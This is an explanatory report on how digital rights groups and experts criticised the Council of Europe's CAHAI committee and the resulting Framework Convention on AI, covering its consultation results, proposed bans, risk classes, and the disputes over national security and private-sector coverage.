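# Civil society and expert criticism of the Council of Europe's Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)

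## What CAHAI was, what it produced and who criticised it

The Council of Europe's Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) worked from 2019 to 2021 to find out whether a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) was feasible and what it should contain. A successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), then negotiated the treaty. Foreign ministers adopted it, the Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, on 17 May 2024.

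Digital rights groups and other non-governmental organisations followed CAHAI closely, and several had seats in its working groups. They generally approved of its process but disliked the outcome. Four of them expressed both views in AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Statement on the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, issued in December 2021, the day after CAHAI's last session. They praised the Council of Europe for letting some civil society groups participate meaningfully, but regretted "many Member States' clear intention to narrow the scope" of any future law. The disputes that followed concern which uses of AI a treaty should ban outright, how far it should cover national security and private companies, and how much access outsiders should have to the drafting.

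### The Council of Europe and its treaties

The Council of Europe is separate from, and older than, the European Union (EU). Ten states founded the Council in London in 1949, and according to its own summary of its Statute, membership is open to any European state. It now has 46 members, including all 27 EU countries, the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. It had 47 in CAHAI's time, but Russia, which had people in at least two of CAHAI's working groups, lost its membership in March 2022. The organisation's best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces.

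An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every EU country. The Council of Europe has no such power. Its member governments draft a treaty and their Committee of Ministers adopts the text, but adoption binds no state. A state that signs the treaty declares that it intends to join. It commits itself to applying the treaty only when it ratifies it, which means giving formal consent, usually after a vote in the national parliament. Even then, the treaty must first enter into force, which requires a minimum number of ratifications.

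States outside Europe can join some of these treaties too. When CAHAI finished its work in late 2021, the Budapest Convention on cybercrime had 66 parties and Convention 108, on data protection, had 55, many of them not Council of Europe members. CAHAI wanted the AI treaty to follow these precedents.

### The mandate and the working groups

On 11 September 2019 the Committee of Ministers told CAHAI to study the feasibility and possible elements of a legal framework for designing, developing and using AI, based on the Council of Europe's existing standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The ministers' deputies approved these terms of reference at their 1353rd meeting, according to a Council of Europe overview (2020). The deputies also asked for broad consultation and, according to CADE's *Council of Europe establishes Ad Hoc Committee on AI*, for attention to existing international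 law and to a gender perspective.

This was a mandate to study and recommend. Negotiation would come later, in another committee.

CAHAI divided the work among three groups, which reported to a plenary of all the delegations:

- The policy development group worked on the feasibility study in 2020. In January 2021 it settled on two further tasks, which its co-chairs describe in Teves and Turbek's *Progress Report* (2021): a method for assessing the impact of AI systems, and guidance on AI in the public sector.
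- The legal frameworks group, which first met in February 2021, chose the elements for a possible binding treaty. It set up seven subgroups, one of them solely for "red lines", meaning uses of AI that the law forbids outright.
- The consultations and outreach group ran a public consultation in the spring of 2021.

Governments supplied the members of these groups. Observers also attended, which in this report means organisations admitted to the meetings with the right to speak but not to vote. Canada, Israel, Mexico and the United States had observer status as states. The telecoms company Telefónica sat in both the policy and the legal group, and Facebook sat in the policy group. Academics also took part, including Nathalie Smuha, a legal researcher at KU Leuven, who sat in the legal group as an independent expert.

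The legal group's co-chairs, Valcke and Villa, explain in their *Progress Report* (2021) that the secretariat had written a confidential set of model provisions, laid out like the articles of a treaty, to help members picture the result. They stress that these provisions were not a basis for negotiation and that the group's final product would describe elements "without presenting them in the format of a legal text". This makes CAHAI's recommendations harder to compare with the finished treaty than draft articles would be, since many of them name a subject for a provision without specifying how strong it should be.

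### The feasibility study of December 2020

CAHAI's first main output was the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), numbered CAHAI(2020)23 and dated 17 December 2020. More than 200 members, participants and observers attended the online plenary that adopted it, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (2020).

CAHAI took a deliberately wide view of its subject. It treated "AI" as a blanket term that covers older rule-based programs as well as machine learning, and wanted any legal definition to be neutral between technologies. A narrowly technical definition might soon be obsolete, it reasoned, while a vague one would let each country apply the law in its own way. (A few members wanted the boundary drawn more clearly.)

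The case for new law starts from three features of AI systems. The first is scale, since a system with an error rate close to zero can still harm thousands of people if it processes millions. The second is opacity, which makes it difficult to trace how a result came about and, when many parties are involved, who should answer for it. The third is feedback, because a system that retrains on its own biased decisions can entrench the bias in a way that is hard to detect. CAHAI accepted that existing human rights law applies to AI but argued that it leaves gaps.

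Digital Watch's *Council of Europe's CAHAI adopts feasibility study on AI legal framework* lists several ways states could fill the gaps in existing rules. They could add a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, modernise the cybercrime or data protection treaties, or write a new binding instrument. *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a plain-language companion to the feasibility study, reports the conclusion that existing rules were inadequate and that a new legal framework, anchored in nine principles, was necessary. CAHAI was still cautious about the form of that framework. It asked the Committee of Ministers to let it work out the elements of a framework that, according to MediaLaws, "could include" a binding instrument.

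### The Possible Elements paper of December 2021

A year later, CAHAI had dropped its caution on that point. Its final recommendations, *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence*, called for a "legally binding transversal instrument", meaning a general treaty that applies across all sectors. CAHAI adopted the paper at its sixth and last plenary, from 30 November to 2 December 2021. The proposed framework has three layers, and only the first was certain to be binding.

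The first layer, the treaty, would cover public and private actors and follow a risk-based approach, in which legal duties grow with the risk that a system poses. Some basic requirements, such as transparency, would apply to every system. CAHAI also listed rights for people affected by automated decisions: to learn that an AI system is involved, to deal with a human in addition to or instead of the machine, and to have an effective remedy before a national authority. The treaty would also protect whistle-blowers. States would consider setting up independent supervisory authorities, and a committee of the parties would support the treaty's implementation. CAHAI left open how far the treaty would apply to national security and to "dual use" systems, which can serve both civilian and military purposes.

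The second layer is HUDERIA, the human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment. Every AI system would first go through an initial review, and a full assessment would follow only if that review found clear and objective signs of risk. The four steps of the full assessment would be to identify the risks, judge their likelihood and severity, examine who is responsible for managing them, and choose measures to reduce them, with continuing evaluation afterwards. Democracy and the rule of law are harder to measure than individual rights, so the policy group had agreed to use human rights as proxies for them. For example, a system that hampers free elections or freedom of assembly also harms democracy. CAHAI recommended that the HUDERIA model be non-binding.

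The third layer consists of further instruments for particular sectors, which could be binding or non-binding. CAHAI mainly had the public sector in mind, and suggested rules for each stage from design and procurement to deployment, including public registers of the AI systems that authorities use. It also thought that election manipulation, including micro-targeting and deepfakes, might fit better in a sectoral instrument than in the treaty.

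Comparing the final paper with the progress report of June 2021 shows some of the narrowing that the NGOs complained of. In that report, Valcke and Villa had put six "more political" questions to the plenary. One was whether to regulate research. The secretariat had proposed ethics committees and compulsory ethics review before research began. The final paper includes neither, but it keeps the "regulatory sandboxes" from the same proposal, in which developers test systems under a regulator's supervision. Another question was whether states should have a common duty to make developers and users liable for damage. CAHAI said only that it would be useful to examine the matter. A third was how much detail to go into on public administration. CAHAI chose general prescriptions only, and left health care, education and social benefits to sectoral instruments that might or might not follow. In all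 three cases CAHAI took the less demanding course, though each choice has an obvious defence, since a general treaty cannot regulate everything and many governments had to agree on it.

### The critics

Eight organisations come up most often in this story, and their positions differed a good deal.

AlgorithmWatch, Access Now and Homo Digitalis were all observers in CAHAI, so they were partly criticising a process they had worked on. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group based in Berlin and Zurich, studies how automated systems affect people. Access Now is an international digital rights organisation. Both had seats in CAHAI's policy group and legal group. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, reported that its co-founder Eleftherios Chelioudakis spent four months helping to write the feasibility study (Homo Digitalis, 2020).

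The Conference of International NGOs (INGOs), the Council of Europe's own body for representing international NGOs, had a different standing because it took part in CAHAI as an institution of the organisation. One of its two alternating representatives was Francesca Fanucci, a senior legal adviser at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which works on the law that governs civil society. Through her, ECNL had a voice in CAHAI but no seat of its own. ECNL published the December 2021 statement on its website but is not among the signatories.

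It is less clear what role was played in CAHAI by Global Partners Digital, a London group that promotes human rights in digital policy, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy organisation in Washington. Neither appears in the legal group's member list of June 2021. CAIDP was following CAHAI by December 2020, when it reported on the plenary in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *CAHAI Approves Feasibility Study for AI Legal Standards*. Both groups signed AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Civil Society Statement ahead of the Inaugural Meeting* (2022), which states that its five signatories had contributed to CAHAI "as observer organisations". Both were observers in the successor committee, CAI, from its first meeting.

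European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights groups, was working on the EU's AI Act. On 30 November 2021, the day CAHAI's last plenary opened, EDRi and 119 other organisations launched a statement on the Act, *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021). Access Now and AlgorithmWatch helped to draft it, so some of the same people were pressing similar demands on the EU and the Council of Europe at once. EDRi had no seat in the legal group. It could have answered the public consultation, which was open to any organisation, but there is no sign of it in the joint statements on the Council of Europe's work.

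The table lists the signatories of those statements. The last of the three is Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), which the European consumer organisation BEUC also joined.

| Organisation | Seat in the legal group, June 2021 | Statement of December 2021 | Statement of April 2022 | Statement of January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch | yes | signed | signed | signed |
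| Access Now | yes | no | signed | signed |
| Homo Digitalis | yes | signed | no | signed |
| Conference of INGOs | yes | signed | signed | signed |
| ECNL | through the Conference of INGOs | no | no | no |
| Global Partners Digital | no | signed | signed | signed |
| CAIDP | no | no | signed | signed |
| EDRi | no | no | no | no |

### From CAHAI to the treaty

- **September 2019:** the Committee of Ministers sets up CAHAI.
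- **December 2020:** CAHAI adopts the feasibility study.
- **December 2021:** CAHAI adopts the Possible Elements paper and holds its last session.
- **4 April 2022:** CAI meets for the first time.
- **17 May 2024:** foreign ministers adopt the Framework Convention in Strasbourg, as Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI* reported.
- **5 September 2024:** the treaty opens for signature in Vilnius. Ten parties sign that day, among them the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States.
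- **15 May 2026:** the EU ratifies, the first party to do so.
- **15 June 2026:** Albania signs, which by the count of the Council of Europe (2026) makes 21 signatories.

As of December 2026 the treaty is not in force. The Council of Europe explained when Canada and Japan signed that the treaty takes effect a little over three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed only the EU's ratification, to which the European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101. Even if four more had arrived the next day, the treaty could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

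The EU's ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. None of its 27 countries has signed in its own name. Four other members, Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey, have not signed either. Unless some of these countries sign, the three ratifications will have to come from the fifteen member states that have signed, which include the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Ukraine, Andorra and San Marino.

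## Bans and risk classes: what the critics asked for and what CAHAI recommended

In the spring of 2021, between its feasibility study and its final recommendations, CAHAI asked organisations what a law on AI should contain. Large majorities wanted binding law, and smaller majorities wanted bans. The Possible Elements paper later allowed for bans but recommended none, and the treaty left the decision to each state.

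### The consultation of 2021

The questionnaire was open to institutions, but not to individuals, from 30 March to 9 May 2021. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021), 260 organisations answered, 234 of them based in Europe. Civil society sent 31% of the responses, governments and public administrations 28%, academics 20% and business 19%. CAHAI's legal group was to treat the results as a "non-binding support tool".

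The clearest result was distrust of self-regulation. Most respondents (85%) disagreed that company self-regulation is enough to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and about three quarters disagreed that it works better than government regulation.

Opinion on bans was more divided. Of the respondents, 55% would ban AI systems "proven to violate human rights or undermine democracy or the rule of law". That is a modest figure, given that the question concerned systems whose harm was already established. Only 6% opposed a ban, but 34% chose "other", and few of them explained why. One government proposed that developers should first have to correct a system that violates rights by accident, and that the system should be removed if they failed. It would still immediately ban systems whose purpose conflicts with human rights, such as social scoring. The secretariat guessed that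 most of the "other" group would have accepted strict regulation, perhaps including a moratorium, which the question had not offered.

Three further questions asked about systems that merely pose a risk. "Risk" here meant the severity of the harm, and "probability" its likelihood.

| Type of system | Ban | Moratorium | Binding law | Self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, high probability | 29% | 11% | 52% | 5% |
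| High risk, low probability | 7% | 13% | 61% | 13% |
| Low risk, high probability | 4% | 5% | 58% | 28% |

Most respondents wanted legal rules even for low-risk systems, but fewer than a third wanted to ban systems likely to do serious harm.

Facial recognition in public spaces divided respondents further. 53% wanted to prohibit it, 25% did not, and 22% had no opinion or were indifferent. The secretariat concluded that there was no consensus. It also noted that, in comments on risky applications, civil society groups used the word "surveillance" almost two hundred times, public bodies just under twenty times and companies barely ten.

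### How far the figures can be trusted

The respondents were self-selected, so the percentages describe only the organisations that answered. Some of them had help from ECNL, whose "answering guide" to the questionnaire, *Council of Europe Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2021), supplied recommended choices and ready-written text. ECNL wrote the guide mainly for groups that do not usually work on digital rights, and asked readers to share it.

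At least one group copied from ECNL. The Council of Europe's *Compilation of responses to the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021) includes a submission from a European committee on home-based child and family services whose answers on legal gaps and on liability match ECNL's word for word, down to a missing space before a bracket. This is not improper, and such campaigns are common in public consultations, but it means that some of the 260 answers were not independent of each other.

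The guide probably did not decide the outcome, though. ECNL recommended defining AI by its role in automated decision-making, and only about 35 respondents from all sectors chose that definition. Civil society groups sent about 80 responses, so most of them must not have followed ECNL's advice on at least that question.

The format of the questions was a bigger problem, because respondents could name at most three risky areas and five risky applications. Global Partners Digital, in *Council of Europe Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2021), objected that AI poses high risks in far more than three areas, and that ranking broad sectors without room for nuance "minimises the usefulness of this question and the results obtained". EDRi made the same complaint. The secretariat replied that a short list forces respondents to set priorities, which the drafters needed. That is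 a fair defence of the ranking, but the limit also means that the totals understate concern, since an organisation that left an application out of its top five may still have thought it dangerous.

ECNL's *AI policy, message delivered* (2021) wrongly reported that 92% of respondents named the scoring of individuals among the greatest risks. The official count is 166 of 260, or 64%. Someone probably mistook the end of the axis on the official bar chart, 180, for the number of respondents, since 166 is 92% of 180. ECNL's other four figures for this question also match a division by 180. For example, it gave 91% for facial recognition in law enforcement, which 164 respondents (63%) had named.

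The same error seems to have affected a chart of preferred safeguards, whose axis ends at 250, turning 49% support for certification into a 51% majority. ECNL also presented the 58% support for binding law as the answer for systems with low risk and low probability. CAHAI never asked about those systems, because the secretariat considered that case unproblematic.

The official analysis gives a figure of 20% for "justice" as an area of high risk, but this is its share of all the boxes ticked. Of the 260 respondents, 140 (54%) named it. None of these corrections changes the order of the answers. Scoring and facial recognition still come first, and emotion analysis at work (129) is third.

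### The objections to a risk-based approach

Critics of the risk-based approach feared that if an AI system was placed in a low risk class, people whose rights it violated might have few rules to rely on.

EDRi put the case most strongly in its response of 5 May 2021, which the Council of Europe published in full. It refused to start from the opportunities that AI offers and then subtract the risks; the protection of fundamental rights "must be the starting point in all contexts". It also doubted that anyone could read the danger of a system off its sector or its design, because a system in use often behaves differently from the same system in development. EDRi therefore asked for outright prohibitions on:

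- biometric mass surveillance, meaning the indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted surveillance of people's bodies or faces in public places
- AI at borders and in migration control
- social scoring, and systems that determine access to social rights and benefits
- predictive policing
- risk assessment tools in criminal justice
- any other use that unduly restricts human rights

In ordinary risk management, a low probability offsets a severe harm. EDRi, however, would ban high-risk systems even when the harm was unlikely, while ECNL chose a moratorium in that case. EDRi still accepted some use of risk classes, since it wanted mandatory controls on developers of high-risk AI and "potentially also lower risk AI", which requires telling the two apart. It objected to using a risk class to decide whether a practice is acceptable at all.

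Some of the critics' proposals did not depend on classifying AI systems by risk. ECNL wanted people to have the right to refuse to be subject to an AI system and still get the same service another way. EDRi backed Homo Digitalis's proposal for a right to receive reasons whenever a public authority uses AI to help make a decision.

CDT Europe, the European arm of the American digital rights organisation Center for Democracy & Technology, accepted the risk-based approach and tried to improve it. It wanted regulators to consider the probability of a use, its impact, and whether people can avoid it. A job applicant, for instance, has little choice about the recruiter's software. CDT Europe also pointed out that a small change of purpose can change the risk completely, as when a seemingly harmless music recommender begins to analyse users' voices for their emotional state. Because a classification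 made in advance is only a prediction, it asked for human rights impact assessments after deployment as well. It also wanted the groups most exposed to harm to help set the risk categories.

Two related demands were directed at the EU, so CAHAI cannot be said to have ignored them. ECNL was writing about EU law when it called for rules at every level of risk, not only for high-risk systems. Access Now had argued earlier in 2021 for regulating AI by rights instead of risks, but it addressed that argument to the EU, which was then preparing the AI Act.

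### What CAHAI recommended on risk

CAHAI kept the risk-based approach. In the Council of Europe's Possible Elements paper, it proposed classes such as low, high and unacceptable risk, and asked for criteria that are "concrete, clear, and with an objective basis". It suggested criteria including a system's autonomy, transparency, data quality and scale of use, the involvement of vulnerable people, and whether any harm could be reversed. The list, which CAHAI meant as a minimum, omits CDT Europe's point about people who cannot opt out.

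CAHAI's recommendations met part of the objection. The initial review would cover systems in every sector, and a system put to a new use would need reassessment, which deals with the music app in CDT Europe's example. CAHAI also recommended that the rights to a remedy, to notice and to human contact apply to all systems that help decide people's legal rights or other significant interests, whatever their risk class. This gave the rights-first camp much of what it wanted, though the rights would be subject to exceptions in national law.

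CAHAI did not specify who would carry out the initial review. If developers did it, they would largely decide whether their own products need a full assessment.

The consultation and the outcome differ most on HUDERIA, the impact assessment. Of the respondents, 79% wanted such assessments in a binding instrument and 13% preferred a non-binding one, but CAHAI recommended a "non-legally binding model". The gap is narrower than it looks because CAHAI separated the duty to assess from the method. It wrote that an extensive assessment should be "mandated" where there are clear signs of risk, and that some of the criteria might have to go into the treaty. Only the HUDERIA model could stay outside it. Without a common method, however, each state can decide what counts as a sufficient assessment.

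### Were the red lines weak?

In paragraph 21 of the Possible Elements paper, CAHAI recommended that the treaty "provide for the possibility" of a full or partial moratorium or ban on systems that present an unacceptable risk, and that states consider the same for research and development. Its examples were the use of biometrics to identify or categorise people or to infer their characteristics or emotions, particularly where this leads to mass surveillance, and social scoring that determines access to essential services. CAHAI said these "may require particular attention, taking into account possible legitimate exceptions".

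CAHAI recommended that a state consider a ban only if it has objectively identified an unacceptable risk and, after careful examination, found no other feasible and equally efficient way to reduce it. It also recommended a procedure for lifting the ban once the risk has fallen far enough.

CAHAI chose the subjects of the three most frequent consultation answers as its examples. It left out predictive policing and the prediction of reoffending, which fewer respondents named but which EDRi also wanted to prohibit.

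| Application | Respondents naming it, of 260 | EDRi's position | CAHAI's paragraph 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring of individuals | 166 | ban | example, if it determines access to essential services |
| Facial recognition for law enforcement | 164 | ban | example, as biometric identification |
| Emotion analysis at work | 129 | ban | example, as biometric inference of emotions |
| Systems to prevent crimes | 86 | ban on predictive policing | not mentioned |
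| Prediction of reoffending | 82 | ban | not mentioned |
| Allocation of social services | 59 | ban | only where it involves social scoring |

The charge of weakness is largely justified, because paragraph 21 prohibits nothing. A state can ban a technology on its own territory without a treaty, so a "possibility" of banning adds little unless the treaty also names the practice or obliges states to act. According to the secretariat's own earlier analysis, a well-defined list of prohibited applications that was not subject to interpretation was crucial to any general ban, but CAHAI supplied examples instead.

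The conditions also shift the burden of proof. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state that interferes with privacy must show that the interference is necessary. CAHAI restated that test elsewhere in the paper and did not propose to weaken it. But under paragraph 21, a ban must be necessary, and its supporters must show that nothing milder would work.

Whether a ban should be reversible depends on what is wrong with the technology. CDT Europe objected that facial recognition misidentifies dark-skinned people and women more often, and that it enables racial profiling and indiscriminate surveillance. It suggested considering a moratorium on police use until robust safeguards exist. Paragraph 21 would accommodate that suggestion quite well, along with Global Partners Digital's request for mechanisms to restrict applications whose risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated. EDRi and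 ECNL thought that mass surveillance is inherently incompatible with human rights, so a ban that lapses when the technology improves would not address their objection. Better accuracy might make the surveillance worse.

### The case for modest standards

CAHAI had reasons to be cautious. Its own consultation had found no consensus on facial recognition, and only slightly more than a quarter of the responses had come from governments, which would have to ratify the treaty.

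Marten Breuer, a legal scholar, gave another reason in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe as an AI Standard Setter* (2022), published on the day the treaty negotiations began. He argued that a treaty open to states outside Europe can only set minimum standards, because an over-ambitious one might find little acceptance. He also warned that the emphasis on minimum standards could produce rules more lenient than the EU's. Breuer read paragraph 21 too generously when he wrote that CAHAI "identifies certain 'red lines'" and compared them to the prohibited practices in the EU's draft AI Act. CAHAI only listed things to watch.

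His argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can know how many of the 21 signatories a list of bans would have put off. The finished treaty contains no explicit bans, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan all signed it, which is some evidence in his favour. But only the EU had ratified it by October 2026, so modest standards have not brought quick ratification.

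CAHAI could have taken a middle course by recommending a short list of bans, with narrow exceptions, on the practices that worried respondents most. Breuer's argument is stronger against long or strict lists than against this one. But even a short list would probably have had to address police facial recognition, where the disagreement was greatest.

### The treaty's clause on bans

Critics were still asking for red lines at the end of the negotiations. On 11 April 2024, five weeks before ministers adopted the treaty, Amnesty International's *Recommendations to the Parliamentary Assembly and Committee of Ministers* (2024) called for explicit bans on public facial recognition, social scoring, predictive policing, biometric categorisation, emotion recognition, and risk assessment and profiling tools that violate the rights of migrants, refugees and asylum seekers. Most of these were on EDRi's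 list three years earlier.

Article 16(4) of the draft left each state to assess the need for a "moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" on uses it considered incompatible with human rights. Amnesty called this "an inadequate approach" to technologies that are fundamentally incompatible with those rights. It cited the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who had called in 2021 for an express ban on AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. But the High Commissioner recommended only a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces, to last at least until authorities could show that the technology met privacy standards and had no significant problems of accuracy or discrimination. That is closer to CAHAI's reversible ban than to Amnesty's permanent one.

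Article 16(4) of the adopted treaty keeps the same approach, requiring each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures where it considers certain uses of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty does not include the list Amnesty asked for.

Article 16(4) is firmer than paragraph 21 in one respect and looser in others. It makes assessing the need for a ban a duty, and it drops CAHAI's condition that no milder measure would work. It also omits CAHAI's examples, biometrics and social scoring, and lets each state decide what it "considers" incompatible. A government that assesses live facial recognition and finds it acceptable has therefore met the requirement.

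The treaty also dropped the risk classes. Article 16 requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, graduated by the severity and probability of harm, but it defines no risk categories and does not require an initial review of every system. HUDERIA stayed outside the treaty, as CAHAI had suggested. In November 2024, CAI adopted a HUDERIA methodology as non-binding guidance, so parties may use another method to assess risks. The methodology has four parts: an analysis of risks in context, engagement with the people affected, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan to mitigate them.

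## National security and private companies: the dispute over what the treaty should cover

In the AlgorithmWatch statement of December 2021, the four signatories accused member states of narrowing the future law and weakening its safeguards. They did not name those states or say which uses of AI the states wanted to leave out, and they did not mention companies.

The complaint applies to only part of what CAHAI had just recommended. In paragraph 6 of the Council of Europe's Possible Elements paper, CAHAI excluded national defence and postponed the question of national security and dual use, noting "possible difficulties". It did not narrow the treaty's coverage of companies. Paragraphs 9 and 11 treat public and private actors alike, and in paragraph 12, on scope, CAHAI called for a treaty that applies to the design, development and application of AI regardless of who carries them out. It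 also allowed for "potential exceptions" but did not name any. CAHAI therefore left the security question to the negotiators, while the dispute about companies surfaced only during the negotiations.

### Defence, national security and dual use

CAHAI had to leave out defence because Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's Statute excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the organisation's scope. The founding states probably excluded it because eight of the ten had signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949, a month before the Statute, and so already had another forum for defence. The other two, Ireland and Sweden, were neutral.

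Article 1(d) of the Statute does not mention national security, which includes intelligence work and much surveillance of civilians. In its explanatory report to the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) acknowledges that the European Convention on Human Rights and several other human rights treaties already cover national security. The Convention's necessity test also applies to security measures. Leaving national security out of the AI treaty was therefore a political choice that the Statute did not require.

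On 4 April 2022, the day CAI first met, AlgorithmWatch and four other observers threatened to oppose any treaty that did not cover national security and potential dual-use systems. Their first three demands were:

1. to cover AI systems used for national security, "unambiguously". The signatories were most worried about surveillance tools, whose chilling effects are worst for groups already at risk of discrimination.
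2. to cover all civilian uses of systems that could also serve military purposes.
3. to make the treaty reinforce existing human rights law, without replacing or undermining it.

The second demand rested on the argument that almost any AI system could be called "dual use". Software that recognises objects in holiday photographs, for example, might also recognise them in drone footage. If the treaty exempted every system that *could* have a military use, it would cover very little. The signatories wanted the exemption to depend on how a system was actually used. CAHAI had not proposed so wide an exemption, but it had left "dual use" undefined, so the concern was reasonable.

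The signatories supported their third demand by citing CAHAI's warning that a new treaty might duplicate or fragment existing law. CAHAI had drawn a more cautious conclusion from that warning, recommending new or adapted rights only where existing standards proved insufficient. That reasoning can also support a more limited treaty, which the signatories did not want.

None of the demands concerned companies, probably because CAHAI had already recommended covering them.

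### The EU waits for its AI Act

At CAI's second meeting, in September 2022, the European Commission unexpectedly asked for more time to align the treaty with the EU's AI Act. Global Partners Digital's *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022) explains that EU countries could then no longer negotiate individually until they had given the Commission a mandate, and that the November meeting was moved to January 2023. They granted the mandate in November 2022. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on seven interviews, mostly with people involved in the talks, reports that Commission officials deliberately slowed the negotiations and that serious work began only in spring 2023.

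Global Partners Digital objected that a delay would make countries outside the EU, which the AI Act would mostly not cover, wait longer for binding rules. It also feared that the delay would set back the progress CAHAI and CAI had made and prolong the absence of safeguards.

Eight observer organisations made a more institutional argument in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society responds to the Council of Europe Treaty on AI*. The ministries working on the AI Act mainly regulated the EU's internal market, they wrote, while those in Strasbourg were responsible for fundamental rights. Aligning the two texts would diminish the Council of Europe. They also opposed a proposal to work on less consequential parts, such as the preamble, in the meantime. CAHAI had already dealt with many of the difficult issues, they argued, with support from EU governments. (Four of the eight had said in April that CAHAI's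 recommendations fell short. Faced with something weaker, they began to defend them.)

The EU had a practical reason to wait, since it could hardly accept treaty duties that might conflict with a law it was still writing. Aligning the treaty with that law, the AI Act, mattered more than the delay. The Commission's original proposal for the Act explicitly exempted military uses but not national security. According to Hoxtell, member governments insisted on exempting both, and the Commission then had no mandate to bring national security into the treaty. The observers were right to worry about this. But alignment helped them on the question of companies, because the AI Act regulates companies and the Commission wanted the treaty to do so too.

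### Which governments wanted which exemptions

The governments negotiated in a closed drafting group and did not publish their positions, so the evidence comes from leaks and interviews. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (June 2023) reported that the United States, supported by the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel, wanted to limit the treaty to public bodies. The EU objected to a recent US proposal for an "opt-in", under which the treaty would apply only to AI designed, developed or used by or for the state unless a government declared that it would go further.

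Euractiv added that the Council of Europe's secretariat had tolerated the idea to attract more countries. One anonymous source suggested that the secretariat also hoped for American money to promote the treaty, but a single anonymous source is weak evidence for that claim.

The talks stalled in January 2024 over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if it did, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*. The EU proposed an "opt-out" instead, which would cover companies unless a government declared otherwise. By the final round in March, the governments seeking to exempt companies were the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, according to Computerworld's *US pushes to weaken international human rights treaty*,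 which cited Politico.

Hoxtell reports that US officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, while the EU and other states insisted on an exemption. The Americans reasoned that any country could apply to join, and that a government with a poor human rights record should not be able to join while exempting whatever it called national security. Hoxtell attributes this account to interviews with a government participant and a civil society representative. The civil society representative had little reason to flatter the United States, which makes the account more credible, but two interviews are a narrow basis.

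Hoxtell also explains the American position on companies. Congress had not agreed on how to regulate AI, and President Biden's executive order applied mainly to federal agencies. Existing law allowed US negotiators to accept duties for government contractors, but not for the rest of the private sector.

### The critics' demands in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, eleven organisations demanded a treaty that covered public and private entities and did not exempt national security or national defence. They argued in Digitale Gesellschaft's *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI* (2023) that CAI was considering limits contrary to its mandate and to the scope that CAHAI had "clearly" established. They were right about companies, but CAHAI had taken no position on national security and had recommended excluding national defence. The demand to cover defence was their weakest,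 because it also conflicted with the Statute.

The same statement expanded on the April 2022 demand about existing human rights law. The signatories feared that if the treaty turned established rights into "principles", governments would read them as mere guidelines. They also wanted international human rights law to take precedence over national law. All five organisations that had threatened to oppose a narrower treaty signed the statement. It omits that threat but repeats their support for a convention that protects human rights.

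The coalition had grown by 5 March 2024, six days before the last round of talks. ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024) called on governments to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject "blanket exemptions" for national security and defence. Müller's *The Council of Europe's Convention on AI* (2024) puts the signatories at over 90 organisations, as well as prominent academics. EDRi and ECNL signed this time, as did the European Broadcasting Union and EUROMIL, a federation of military associations and trade unions. The demand on security was now easier to defend, since a government can reject a blanket exemption and still accept a narrow one.

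### Article 3 of the treaty

Article 3 of the treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature defines its scope. The table compares it with CAHAI's recommendations.

| Subject | CAHAI's recommendation | Article 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Public authorities | covered | covered |
| Companies acting for public authorities | covered | covered |
| Other companies | covered on the same terms | states must address the risks but choose how |
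| National security | left open | states need not apply the treaty |
| Dual use | left open | not mentioned |
| Research and development | covered | excluded before a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| National defence | excluded | excluded |

The largest retreat from paragraph 12 concerns companies. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova (2025) traced it through the published drafts. The first two drafts applied to both public and private actors and used the terms "AI provider", "AI user" and "AI subject", which CAHAI had wanted the treaty to define. They also gave AI subjects specific rights, such as human review. The drafters removed all of this in the July 2023 version, weeks after the US presented its opt-in.

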